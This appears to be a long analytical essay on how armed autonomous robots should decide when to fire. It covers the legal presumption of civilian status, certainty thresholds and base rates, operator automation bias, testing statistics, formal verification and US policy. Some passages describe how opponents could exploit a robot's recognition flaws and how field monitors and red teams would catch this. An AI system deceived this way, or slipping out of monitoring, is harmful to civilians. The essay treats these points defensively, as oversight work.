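| Take cover | The robot lasts longer without shooting | It may lose sight of the people |
| Withdraw | Distance, which makes a sudden attack less dangerous | It leaves whatever it was guarding |
| Warn | People get a chance to show what they intend | They may not hear, understand or be able to comply |
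| Move closer to look | A better view from a new angle | People may panic and run or shoot, or capture the robot |
| Ask a person | Judgement, and information from elsewhere | The link may fail, or the person may approve without checking |

A robot can hold fire, take cover and call out a warning at the same time. The harder choice is usually between approaching and withdrawing, and it depends on what the robot is there to protect. A reconnaissance robot can back away from almost anything, but a robot that guards a bridge gives up the bridge if it leaves. Movement can also cause harm, since an armoured vehicle that reverses down a road full of refugees can run over and kill someone.

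### Risks a soldier cannot take

Arkin proposes that robots find out whether someone is hostile by using tactics too dangerous for soldiers. A soldier who walks closer for a better look may die, while the loss of a robot costs money and leaves a gap in the defence but kills nobody by itself. For the same reason, he proposes that robots start from "First do no harm" instead of shooting first. He also points out that autonomy can mean deciding when not to fire.

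The moral reason for using the robot this way comes from Michael Walzer, whose principle of double intention is also the basis for the governor's choice of weapon. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that soldiers must accept some danger to themselves to spare civilians. One of his examples comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier who cleared cellars in a French village during the First World War. The safest method was to throw in a bomb and look afterwards, but families might be hiding below, so Richards and another soldier shouted down first. They had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when a young woman, whose family had been too frightened to reply, called out.

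Shouting gave any German soldiers in the cellar a chance to come out firing, and Walzer thinks Richards was right to accept that risk. But he also thinks soldiers need not take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation. A robot can take much more risk before reaching that limit, so an army that sends one loses its best excuse for shooting early. The cellar case also shows why silence after a warning is weak evidence that someone is hostile.

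The robot's survival still matters if people depend on it. If it is a field hospital's only defense against an assault, patients may die if it lets attackers destroy it. Lin and colleagues also list capture and hacking among the dangers of military robots, and a robot that lets strangers walk up to it is easier to capture. Engineers could design the weapon to disable itself when someone tampers with it. A commander who is short of robots may be tempted to set them to defend themselves, but doing so would give up the moral advantage Arkin claims for them.

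### What the law requires in doubt

Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol, which presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It also declared that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. The duty to protect troops matters little when a robot has no troops nearby. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but since 2023 its Defense Department has instructed commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

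The presumption concerns a person's status, so it does not help an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender. Article 41 protects him by forbidding attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The words "should recognise" make it difficult for an army to defend such an attack by saying that its robot had no software for detecting surrender.

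Article 57 requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack when the facts change, including when it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. With an unsupervised robot, the new facts may be apparent only in its sensor data. To take this duty seriously, an army therefore needs a robot that repeats its checks before every shot and a weapon that can be stopped as late as possible. Checking for danger mainly at the start of a task, as some language models do, would not be enough.

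Suspending an attack requires less certainty than cancelling it, because the robot only has to conclude that the facts behind its order are now in doubt, not that the people are civilians. The same article requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A robot that can do without surprise will more often be able to give a warning.

### How sure is sure enough?

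The treaties give no percentage, but a simple calculation shows what a designer assumes by choosing one. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target. Count a wrongful killing as a loss of *H*, a justified shot as a gain of *B*, and holding fire as zero. The expected value of firing is

pB − (1 − p)H

Firing beats holding fire only if this is above zero, which means that *pB* must exceed (1 − *p*)*H*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the robot should fire only if

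p > H / (H + B)

The threshold is 0.99 if a wrongful killing counts 99 times as much as a justified shot, and 0.9 if it counts 9 times as much.

Firing may not be the best option even when *p* passes the threshold. Suppose *H* is 99, *B* is 1 and *p* is 0.995. Firing has an expected value of 0.995 − (0.005 × 99) = 0.5. Suppose the robot could also remove the doubt by moving closer, with a probability *q* of losing the chance to shoot. Looking first is worth 0.995(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.5 unless *q* is about 50% or higher. The robot should therefore usually look first, even when it is 99.5% sure. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing the robot, which matters less than the same risk to a soldier because the robot has no life to protect.

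### When most people are civilians

A recognition system can be highly accurate and still be wrong about many of the people it labels "combatant". If a robot passes 2,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants, and its classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups, it will on average apply that label to 95 combatants and 95 noncombatants.

| | Labelled "combatant" | Labelled "civilian" | Total |
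|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Half of the 190 people labelled "combatant" are civilians, so the probability that a person with that label is a combatant is 0.5, far below 0.99, even though the classifier sounds accurate. To reach 0.99 while still finding 95% of the combatants, the classifier could mislabel only about 1 civilian in 1,980.

Repeated observation can help a great deal if the observations are independent. If they were also equally accurate, two positive results would give a probability of 95%, and three would give 99.7%. Consecutive frames from the same camera are far from independent, because a shovel that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. The robot needs a different angle, another kind of sensor or a change in the person's behaviour, so moving closer is more useful than continuing to observe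 from the same position.

The starting proportion matters just as much. If 19 people in 20 were combatants, a single positive result from the same classifier would be right 99.7% of the time. Declaring an area free of civilians raises the robot's estimate of that proportion before its camera has detected anyone. If the declaration is false, the robot can treat a result as nearly certain when it has only a 50% chance of being right.

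### The objection from rights

Many philosophers would reject the threshold because they think gains for other people cannot simply outweigh a civilian's right not to be killed. The formula has no such limit, since the threshold keeps falling as *B* grows. If the benefit of killing a particular commander were nine times the harm of a wrongful killing, the robot could fire at someone with a 10% chance of being him.

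The objectors are right about the law here, since the presumption of civilian status does not weaken as the target becomes more valuable. Even with a fixed threshold of 0.99, an army that fired 1,000 shots at people who each had exactly a 99% chance of being lawful targets should expect to kill about ten people wrongly.

However, anyone who permits shooting in war accepts some risk of error, because soldiers are never completely certain either. A rights theorist can answer that an honest mistake made after every reasonable precaution differs from treating a civilian's death as an acceptable loss. This is persuasive, but a designer still needs a number for how certain the robot must be before it shoots. The calculation is safest as an additional safeguard. Designers would set a minimum level of certainty that no military gain can lower, apply the legal prohibitions separately, and use the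 calculation only to require more certainty than the minimum.

### When restraint costs lives

People can also die because a robot holds fire. If a gunman is shooting into a crowd, he may kill several more people while the robot waits for a perfect identification. The zero for holding fire was therefore a simplification, and *B* has to include the lives a justified shot would save.

This doesn't mean the robot should lower its standard of certainty whenever something valuable is at risk. Visibly firing at others is strong evidence of hostility, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack while doing so, so the robot may be certain enough to act without knowing whether the gunman is a soldier. He could still be a policeman shooting at the real attacker, so the robot has to look at what he is shooting at. It can also drive between the gunman and the people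 in danger, which few commanders would order a soldier to do.

A sensible rule would be that an attack on people could justify force if the evidence is good enough, but that the robot should take cover or withdraw when it alone is threatened. The law would often allow more force than this, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets even when they threaten nobody. A commander would therefore have to put this restriction in the rules of engagement.

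Opponents who learn that a waved shirt stops the robot from firing can wave one before every attack. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning surrender, but it does not mention destroying a machine. Other rules against misusing a white flag might apply. Armies can make the trick less useful by backing up the robot with barriers, which stop people whether or not their surrender is real, and by keeping soldiers far enough away that an attacker who reaches the robot can capture or destroy nothing else. If the attacker could also take a vital bridge this way, the post needs soldiers.

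### Losing the link

The most attractive fallback is to ask a person, but this requires a working radio link, and the enemy can often choose when to cut it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

This problem is part of a debate in Britain and other NATO countries about whether a person must always choose the target. In late May 2026, Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that a human should be in the process but commanders need to be able to remove that person, because Britain's adversaries will not care about having one. Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana* says it was unclear whether he was announcing a change of policy. Carns also said some British missile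 systems could already identify and hit their own targets. Semafor reported that defence officials were considering lifting the requirement and that other NATO countries were debating a similar relaxation.

Britain's written policy is loosely worded. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the Ministry of Defence insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person who approves each target satisfies this, but so, arguably, does an officer who sets the area and target type beforehand. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* claims the ministry began reviewing its rules in February because they were outdated, but it names no source.

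Britain has since changed prime ministers, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a new government that is expanding military AI, with an agreement to train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data and more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, still told Parliament that human responsibility must remain and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must involve people, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He, too, used the phrase "context-appropriate".

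Carns's argument works best for weapons that stop incoming missiles, where seconds matter and civilians are unlikely to be mistaken for the target. It is much weaker for a robot facing people on foot. A robot is no better at recognising a surrender when its enemy ignores the law. Giving the robot more freedom to fire when its link fails would also give the enemy a reason to jam it.

Locking the robot's weapon whenever it loses contact also has a drawback, because the enemy can then disarm it with a jammer. A compromise is to let the robot finish an attack on a specific target that a person approved before the link failed, provided the attack still passes the robot's checks. It would need contact with a person before attacking anyone else. Many drones already do something similar when they lock on to a vehicle that an operator has chosen.

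### The person who approves without checking

Even when the robot can reach a human operator, the operator may defer to its recommendation instead of exercising judgement. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. Students with the aid were more likely than the others to miss problems it did not flag. They also followed wrong recommendations from the aid, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

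*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested decisions closer to a robot's. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, judged whether one of the images showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at risk, so the size of the effect may be different in combat. The images were also hard to remember, which makes it more reasonable to listen to advice, but the cases in which a robot asks for help are also hard to judge.

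People do not always defer to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the software.

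Time pressure makes checking harder. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that one AI system could let a small army team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing them would have 72 seconds for each, still very little time to work out why a man is waving a shirt. Speed is also an official aim. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* quotes a British plan to be able, by 2030, to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

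A recent strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may show the effects of such haste. Cole and Wilkinson write that the United States allegedly relied on outdated data, that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and did so in days, when such work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Drone Wars UK campaigns against such systems, and the case does not prove that the reviewers deferred to the algorithm. They might have checked carefully and found the same outdated record, and a second check adds little if it relies on the same information as the first.

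The robot could therefore show its operator the video first, ask what the operator sees, and then reveal its own classification. It should not send a picture with the caption "combatant, 95%" and a button marked "approve". It should also list the evidence against an attack and treat the operator's silence as a refusal.

### The bridge case under this rule

At the bridge, the robot holds fire from the start. The rifle suggests that one man is a combatant, but the camera reading justifies high confidence only if the declaration about civilians is still true. The three people who have arrived do not behave like attackers, which is a reason to doubt the declaration. Shooting at the man with the rifle would also endanger the wounded man, and the waved shirt may be a surrender that the robot should recognise. The robot suspends its order to stop armed people, at least for these three, and reports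 why.

It then moves behind cover from which it can still see them, lowers a barrier if the bridge has one, and tells them in their own language to stop. It should tell them to sit down where they are and leave the rifle alone. It should not order the helper to raise his hands, because he would have to drop the wounded man. People moving at two kilometres an hour need three minutes to cover 100 metres, so there is probably time to call an operator and a medic.

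An operator who answers may know that a patrol is missing or that a nearby village has just come under fire. If he approves an attack, the legal prohibitions still apply, and the robot must suspend the attack again if the man puts down his rifle. If nobody answers, the robot keeps its weapon locked against all three and continues to warn them. It should not treat the lack of an answer as approval, however long it waits.

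They may keep walking because an explosion has deafened them, or because they mean to attack. The robot backs away while the barrier holds. It may fire without an answer only if one of them begins an attack on people, the evidence against that person passes the fixed minimum, and the shot is unlikely to hit the wounded man. Reaching into a bag does not meet that test, since the person could be getting a bandage.

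Under this rule, the army may lose the robot and perhaps the bridge if the three are attackers. If they are enemy soldiers who only want to escape, the robot may let lawful targets go. A commander who must keep the bridge should station soldiers far enough away to survive an explosion but close enough to come and search three people and treat a wound.

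## How can a robot be tested for situations nobody has listed?

A robot that holds fire when it is unsure is safer only if it does so reliably, and a commander needs evidence of that before deploying it. Lin and colleagues propose gathering this evidence in stages. An army would first use the robot where mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and let it work near people once it makes no more errors than a typical soldier. They call a long period of rigorous testing and gradual rollout a "moral minimum".

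They suggest kill boxes as an early testing ground, because civilians have presumably fled and valid targets are plentiful. Testers could find out there whether a robot can navigate and hit vehicles, but they would learn little about its restraint, because nobody it should spare is supposed to be there. If some civilians have stayed, the army would be testing the robot on them. A better way to test restraint is to hire actors and lock the weapon. The robot runs its normal software, and the testers record whether it would have fired. They also need scenes in which it should fire, since a robot that never shoots would pass every test of restraint.

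### The first-generation problem

New technology contains errors, which its makers usually correct in the next version. Users can tolerate bugs in a first-generation web browser, but an error in an armed robot may kill someone. Lin and colleagues call this the first-generation problem. They cite an accident in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous cannon operated by the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding 14 others.

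They recommend rigorous testing before deployment but do not expect it to find every flaw. A testing ground is simpler than a battlefield, and the robot's software may have millions of lines of code. Companies test ordinary programs for months before release, and users still find new errors.

The first robots used in a war are therefore still partly being tested. Lin and colleagues ask whether soldiers should be told about the unusual risk, and whether their consent means much if they cannot refuse an order. Nobody asks civilians whether they accept the risk.

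### Can anyone measure the typical soldier?

Lin and colleagues imagine a robot entering a building known to harbour terrorists, where a girl chasing a ball runs towards it. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her. They think a robot might be less likely to shoot because it feels no fear. They also think that performing no worse than a soldier may be good enough until the technology improves.

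To apply this standard, an army needs to know how often a typical soldier attacks someone he should have spared. Armies investigate some wrongful shootings, but they rarely count the encounters that ended without one, so they cannot calculate a rate. The survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin relies on does not give this rate either.

Testers could measure how often soldiers and robots make mistakes by sending both through the same staged scenes with simulated weapons, including one in which the girl with the ball runs at them. This would fairly compare their behavior in an exercise, but the soldiers would know that nobody will kill them. They might make fewer mistakes than in war because they are not afraid, or they might shoot more casually because they know the girl is an actor.

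An average can also hide who suffers from the errors. Suppose soldiers make most of their errors at night and under fire, while the robot makes fewer overall but nearly always mistakes a crutch for a rifle. The robot would meet the standard, but people on crutches would be much worse off.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an army somehow establishes that soldiers fire wrongly in 1 encounter in 1,000, an invented figure. Let *p* be the robot's chance of firing wrongly in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

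(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A robot with 3,000 clean trials has therefore shown, at this level of confidence, that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it makes mistakes during the trials, it needs a longer record to support the same claim:

| Wrongful shots in the trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
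|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

This test is demanding because a robot exactly as good as the soldiers would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. A robot would need a true error rate of about 1 in 4,300 to have an even chance of passing. An army that requires a clean record will therefore reject many robots that meet the human standard, but it will approve some that fall short if it accepts weaker evidence.

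At ten minutes per scene, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, which is feasible. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in a million would take three million trials, or 57 years of continuous testing. Simulation is much faster, but simulated trials without a failure are evidence only about how the robot behaves in the simulation, where people surrender in the way its programmers imagined.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of situations in the trials. Suppose 1 encounter in 5,000 involves a group surrendering with a wounded man, and the robot always shoots such groups. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials include no such group. If none appears and the robot rarely errs elsewhere, it would probably pass. The bound would still be correct, because the robot's overall error rate would be only slightly above 1 in 5,000. Testers should therefore count rare but important situations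 separately. After 300 surrender trials without an error, they could claim an error rate below about 1 in 100 for surrenders like those they staged.

Testers would learn little more from repeating one scene 3,000 times than from running it a few times, so they have to vary it. Six yes-or-no facts about each of three people give 262,144 combinations, which would take about five years to stage. Software testers often use a shortcut that covers every combination of any two facts, which would take only eight scenes for these 18 facts. This finds faults that depend on one or two facts, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when one man is armed, his hands are full, his companion is wounded and a third person is signalling.

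### The chance that the next situation is new

A separate statistical method estimates how often a robot will meet a type of situation that its testers have never seen. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. If *N* is the number of encounters recorded so far and *N*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once, then

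chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

Suppose observers record 1,000 encounters at checkpoints and sort them into types, and 40 types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is then 40/1,000, or 4%, because exactly 40 of the recorded encounters would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999.

This could supply the rate of unforeseen situations missing from the earlier model of a roaming robot. If the robot has five encounters an hour, an invented figure, and 4% of them are of a new type, it will meet a new type about once every five hours.

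It also shows where the remaining risk is. Suppose the robot errs in 1 of 1,000 encounters of familiar types, and 4% of encounters are new:

| Error rate in new situations | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| Every time | 4.1% |

In the last two rows, most of the errors come from new situations. Thousands more trials of familiar scenes would barely change the total number of errors, while a fallback that makes the robot hold fire in unfamiliar ones could greatly reduce it. Testers can check whether it does by keeping some types of scene secret from the designers and using them only in the final trials.

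The estimate depends on how observers define a type. The bridge case is familiar if they record it as "people on foot", but probably new if they record it as "armed man helping a wounded one while a third person signals". Ideally, they would group situations by what the robot ought to do in them. They should settle the categories before they count, because an army that wants a reassuring number can get one by making the categories broad.

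Both calculations assume that future encounters resemble a random sample of past ones. An opponent can deliberately make this false. If he discovers that the robot fires at anyone carrying a long pipe, he can send civilians with pipes past it to provoke a massacre. He can also carry explosives on a stretcher if he knows the robot ignores stretchers. An error that was rare in the trials then happens whenever he wants it to. Errors also stop being independent, because every robot with the same software has the same weakness.

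Armies can prepare by paying a team to deceive the robot. How long the team takes to find a weakness is useful to know, particularly if that time grows as designers make repairs. But if the team finds no weakness in a month, an enemy with a year to look might still find one.

### The villain at the railway switch

Some limits on testing are mathematical. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) demonstrates one using four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway railway car.

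In the first version, someone at a switch must choose between a track with children on it and a track with workers, and neither choice is fully right. In the second, a villain is about to send the trolley towards the workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot, but she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid, so the workers are safe. The right choice in the second and third versions is to leave her alone, but nobody at the scene could know that.

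These excuses don't apply in the fourth version. The villain, now apparently reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch and hands over the complete code. A robot must detain her if some input would make the software send a trolley into the workers, and release her otherwise. The code determines the right answer, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can find it for every piece of software she might write.

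The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program *A* could always solve it, a programmer could build a program *A′* that takes any program and uses *A* to predict whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. *A′* runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When *A′* receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *A* predicts it will do. This contradicts the assumption that *A* is always right, so *A* cannot exist.

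The problem remains even though the villain also promises that her software always finishes quickly, because she could hide any program *B* inside it. When her software receives an input *n* characters long, it runs *B* for *n* steps and sends the trolley towards the workers only if *B* has stopped by then. The software always finishes on time, but whether a disastrous input exists depends on whether *B* ever stops, and no general method can determine that.

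Englert and colleagues adapt the case to war, with drones that land on self-driving vehicles, inspect their software and destroy a convoy if the code is malicious. No drone could judge every possible program correctly.

This result has very little bearing on a robot with a limited task. A robot guarding a bridge has to interpret people, not predict what arbitrary software will do on every possible input. The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but one that is nearly always right might still exist. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. They also don't claim that a human inspector would do better, and neither people nor machines can resolve their first three cases.

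A robot could also avoid the more dangerous error by rejecting any software that comes without a proof of its safety, much as it might hold fire when in doubt. It would wrongly detain some innocent programmers, but it would never approve a malicious switch.

Englert and colleagues think their result supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but this argument seems weak because failing to recognize surrender is far more likely to cause wrongful deaths than the halting problem is. Their better concern is that a government might excuse a war crime by its robot as a "provably unavoidable" exception. The theorem would not justify that excuse, because it does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

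No tool can determine, for every robot's software, whether it will ever issue a forbidden command, but the people who approve weapons can require manufacturers to write software that is easy to check. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers submit a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can verify.

### Proving the decision component

Formal verification supplies such proofs. Trials sample some of the situations a program might face, while a proof covers every situation its specification describes.

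Suppose the last check before firing uses 20 yes-or-no inputs, such as "inside the area", "target surrendering" and "order still in force". A computer can go through all 1,048,576 combinations and confirm that the program never permits a shot when "target surrendering" is true. It can also check sequences of events. If the specification said that a command to stop must always prevent firing, verification would reveal the flaw in Arkin's override, which can turn that command into permission to fire.

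The proof concerns an input named "target surrendering", but it cannot show that this input is true whenever a person is surrendering. That would require a mathematical definition of how surrender looks to a camera, including a shirt waved in fog, a rifle held overhead and gestures nobody has thought of. If the recognition software misses 1 surrender in 20, even a fully verified decision component will treat those people as if they had not surrendered.

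Researchers can prove some properties of recognition software itself, such as that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter the label a neural network gives to a particular image. However, the label may still be wrong, and the proof does not cover other images. Engineers therefore have to prove what they can about the decision component and rely on trials for the sensors, so the complete robot is no more trustworthy than its recognition software.

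### Monitoring and learning after approval

Because trials miss some situations, testing must continue in the field. A separate monitor can compare the robot's behaviour with the conditions of its approval and lock the weapon if the robot breaks them. The robot can also report situations that its testers never staged. If 10% of its encounters are new when the estimate was that 4% would be, the robot is probably working somewhere its approval does not cover, and the army should withdraw it.

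Failures are harder to count in war than in trials, where the testers know which actor was surrendering. A robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will record the attack as correct, and nobody will discover the mistake without examining the body or interviewing the family. A log that shows no errors may therefore mean only that nobody checked. Englert and colleagues want robots to keep a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, with digital signatures that reveal later changes, but the signatures would not correct an entry in which the robot misidentified the target.

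Planning to monitor AI after deployment is not yet routine. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February. The sample is small and includes tools that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey results cannot be generalised to the whole department.

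A robot's 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the software that ran in them. If the robot keeps learning after approval and changes its own recognition network after a week on the road, it may become better at identifying trucks and worse at recognizing surrenders, and the trials no longer support any claim about it. The same is true when engineers install an update to repair a fault.

Freezing the software after testing keeps the test results valid but leaves known faults unfixed. A sensible compromise is to let robots collect examples in the field and to train a new version elsewhere. Testers would repeat all the trials, including those the old version passed, before any robot received the update. An army at war will be tempted to skip this retesting because it takes time.

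### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to use outside reviewers or publish the result. American acquisition rules separately require a legal review of weapons.

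Lawyers reviewing a rifle can examine its ammunition and leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous robot makes part of that choice itself, so lawyers also need to know how it behaves. The Congressional Research Service's April 2016 report *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* warned that lawyers might need technical expertise or even simulations that ordinary reviews do not use. The quality of a legal review therefore depends on the robot's trials. For example, lawyers cannot confirm that a robot spares people who surrender if nobody has tested whether it does.

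The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to speed up some reviews. Under a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

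These rules do not cover robots that attack people, and avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable when a drone is about to hit a base. But the exception for material changes would be hard to apply to a learning system. An update may alter millions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can tell whether the change is material without new trials.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban these weapons. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

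The directive's testing rules address several of the problems above. According to the Congressional Research Service, the hardware and software must work as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again. But the directive sets no maximum error rate or required number of trials, so officials decide how much evidence is enough.

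The department last revised the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023) says in the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core did not change. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits on development.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to issue another revision and required a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but in early December it was unclear whether the department had issued the new version. By law, the department must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains, but the notice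 need not be public.

One decision for the update is what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with testing, because trials matter most for the recognition software.

Other documents suggest that the department expects to give machines more freedom. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

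A new programme called Project Agincourt will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems the department expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the programme's leaders promise systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat is more realistic than a trial ground, and it includes an opponent who adapts. But testing in combat brings back the first-generation problem, since people may die from errors that staged trials could have found. The department may also expand the wrong systems, because commanders can count destroyed vehicles more easily than civilians whom a robot mistook for fighters.

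### Measuring ethical difficulty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has a programme that addresses part of this problem, called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons and is unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. By the end of 2024, DARPA had chosen several teams, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales.

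The teams are to build software that generates many variations of a scenario and makes them gradually harder. For the bridge case, an easy version might show one armed man running at the robot and shooting. A harder one would add the wounded man, and the next would add the shirt and an order that contradicts it. Testers could then report a robot's error rate at each level of difficulty, which would be more informative than a single average. DARPA's descriptions of the programme give no test results, so it is too early to say whether a robot's score would predict how it behaves in the field.

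Someone also has to decide what makes a scenario difficult. Experts may agree that a crowd is harder than an empty road but disagree about whether a possible false surrender is harder than a wounded enemy beside a fuel truck. Scenarios that are difficult for a person may be easy for a robot, or vice versa. A soldier would recognise a child with an ice cream cone at once, but Lin and colleagues cite Sharkey's warning that a patrol robot might mistake the cone for a weapon. Testers who rate difficulty by human judgement would rate that scene as easy, so they might include too few like it.

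Generated scenarios can also give a misleading estimate of how often a robot will meet new situations. If a generator produces 100,000 scenes and no type occurs only once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but this shows only that the generator is unlikely to produce new types of scene. To make the estimate for a war, testers have to count encounters in places like those where the robot will be used, for example by recording what soldiers and remotely controlled robots meet there.

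## May the decision be left to a machine, and who answers for it?

Some philosophers would object to letting a robot decide whom to kill even if it passed every trial its testers could devise. They argue that a program cannot make moral judgements, that killing by machine disrespects the victim, or that nobody could fairly be blamed for the robot's mistakes. Defenders answer that if robots killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do, armies would have a strong reason, and perhaps a duty, to use them.

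### Moral judgement without rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out the objection about judgement in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). In outline, it runs:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
3. A program can only follow rules.
4. So no program can have moral judgement.

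The second premise goes back at least to 1979, when John McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, a case would eventually turn up in which applying it mechanically was plainly wrong. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives murder as an example. Intentionally killing someone is murder unless it happens in lawful combat, in self-defence or after a fair trial, so a machine that recognised murder would have to understand intention, rights and legitimacy. Even a perfect list of exceptions would not capture why murder is a great evil, which he thinks depends on a network of moral and emotional responses.

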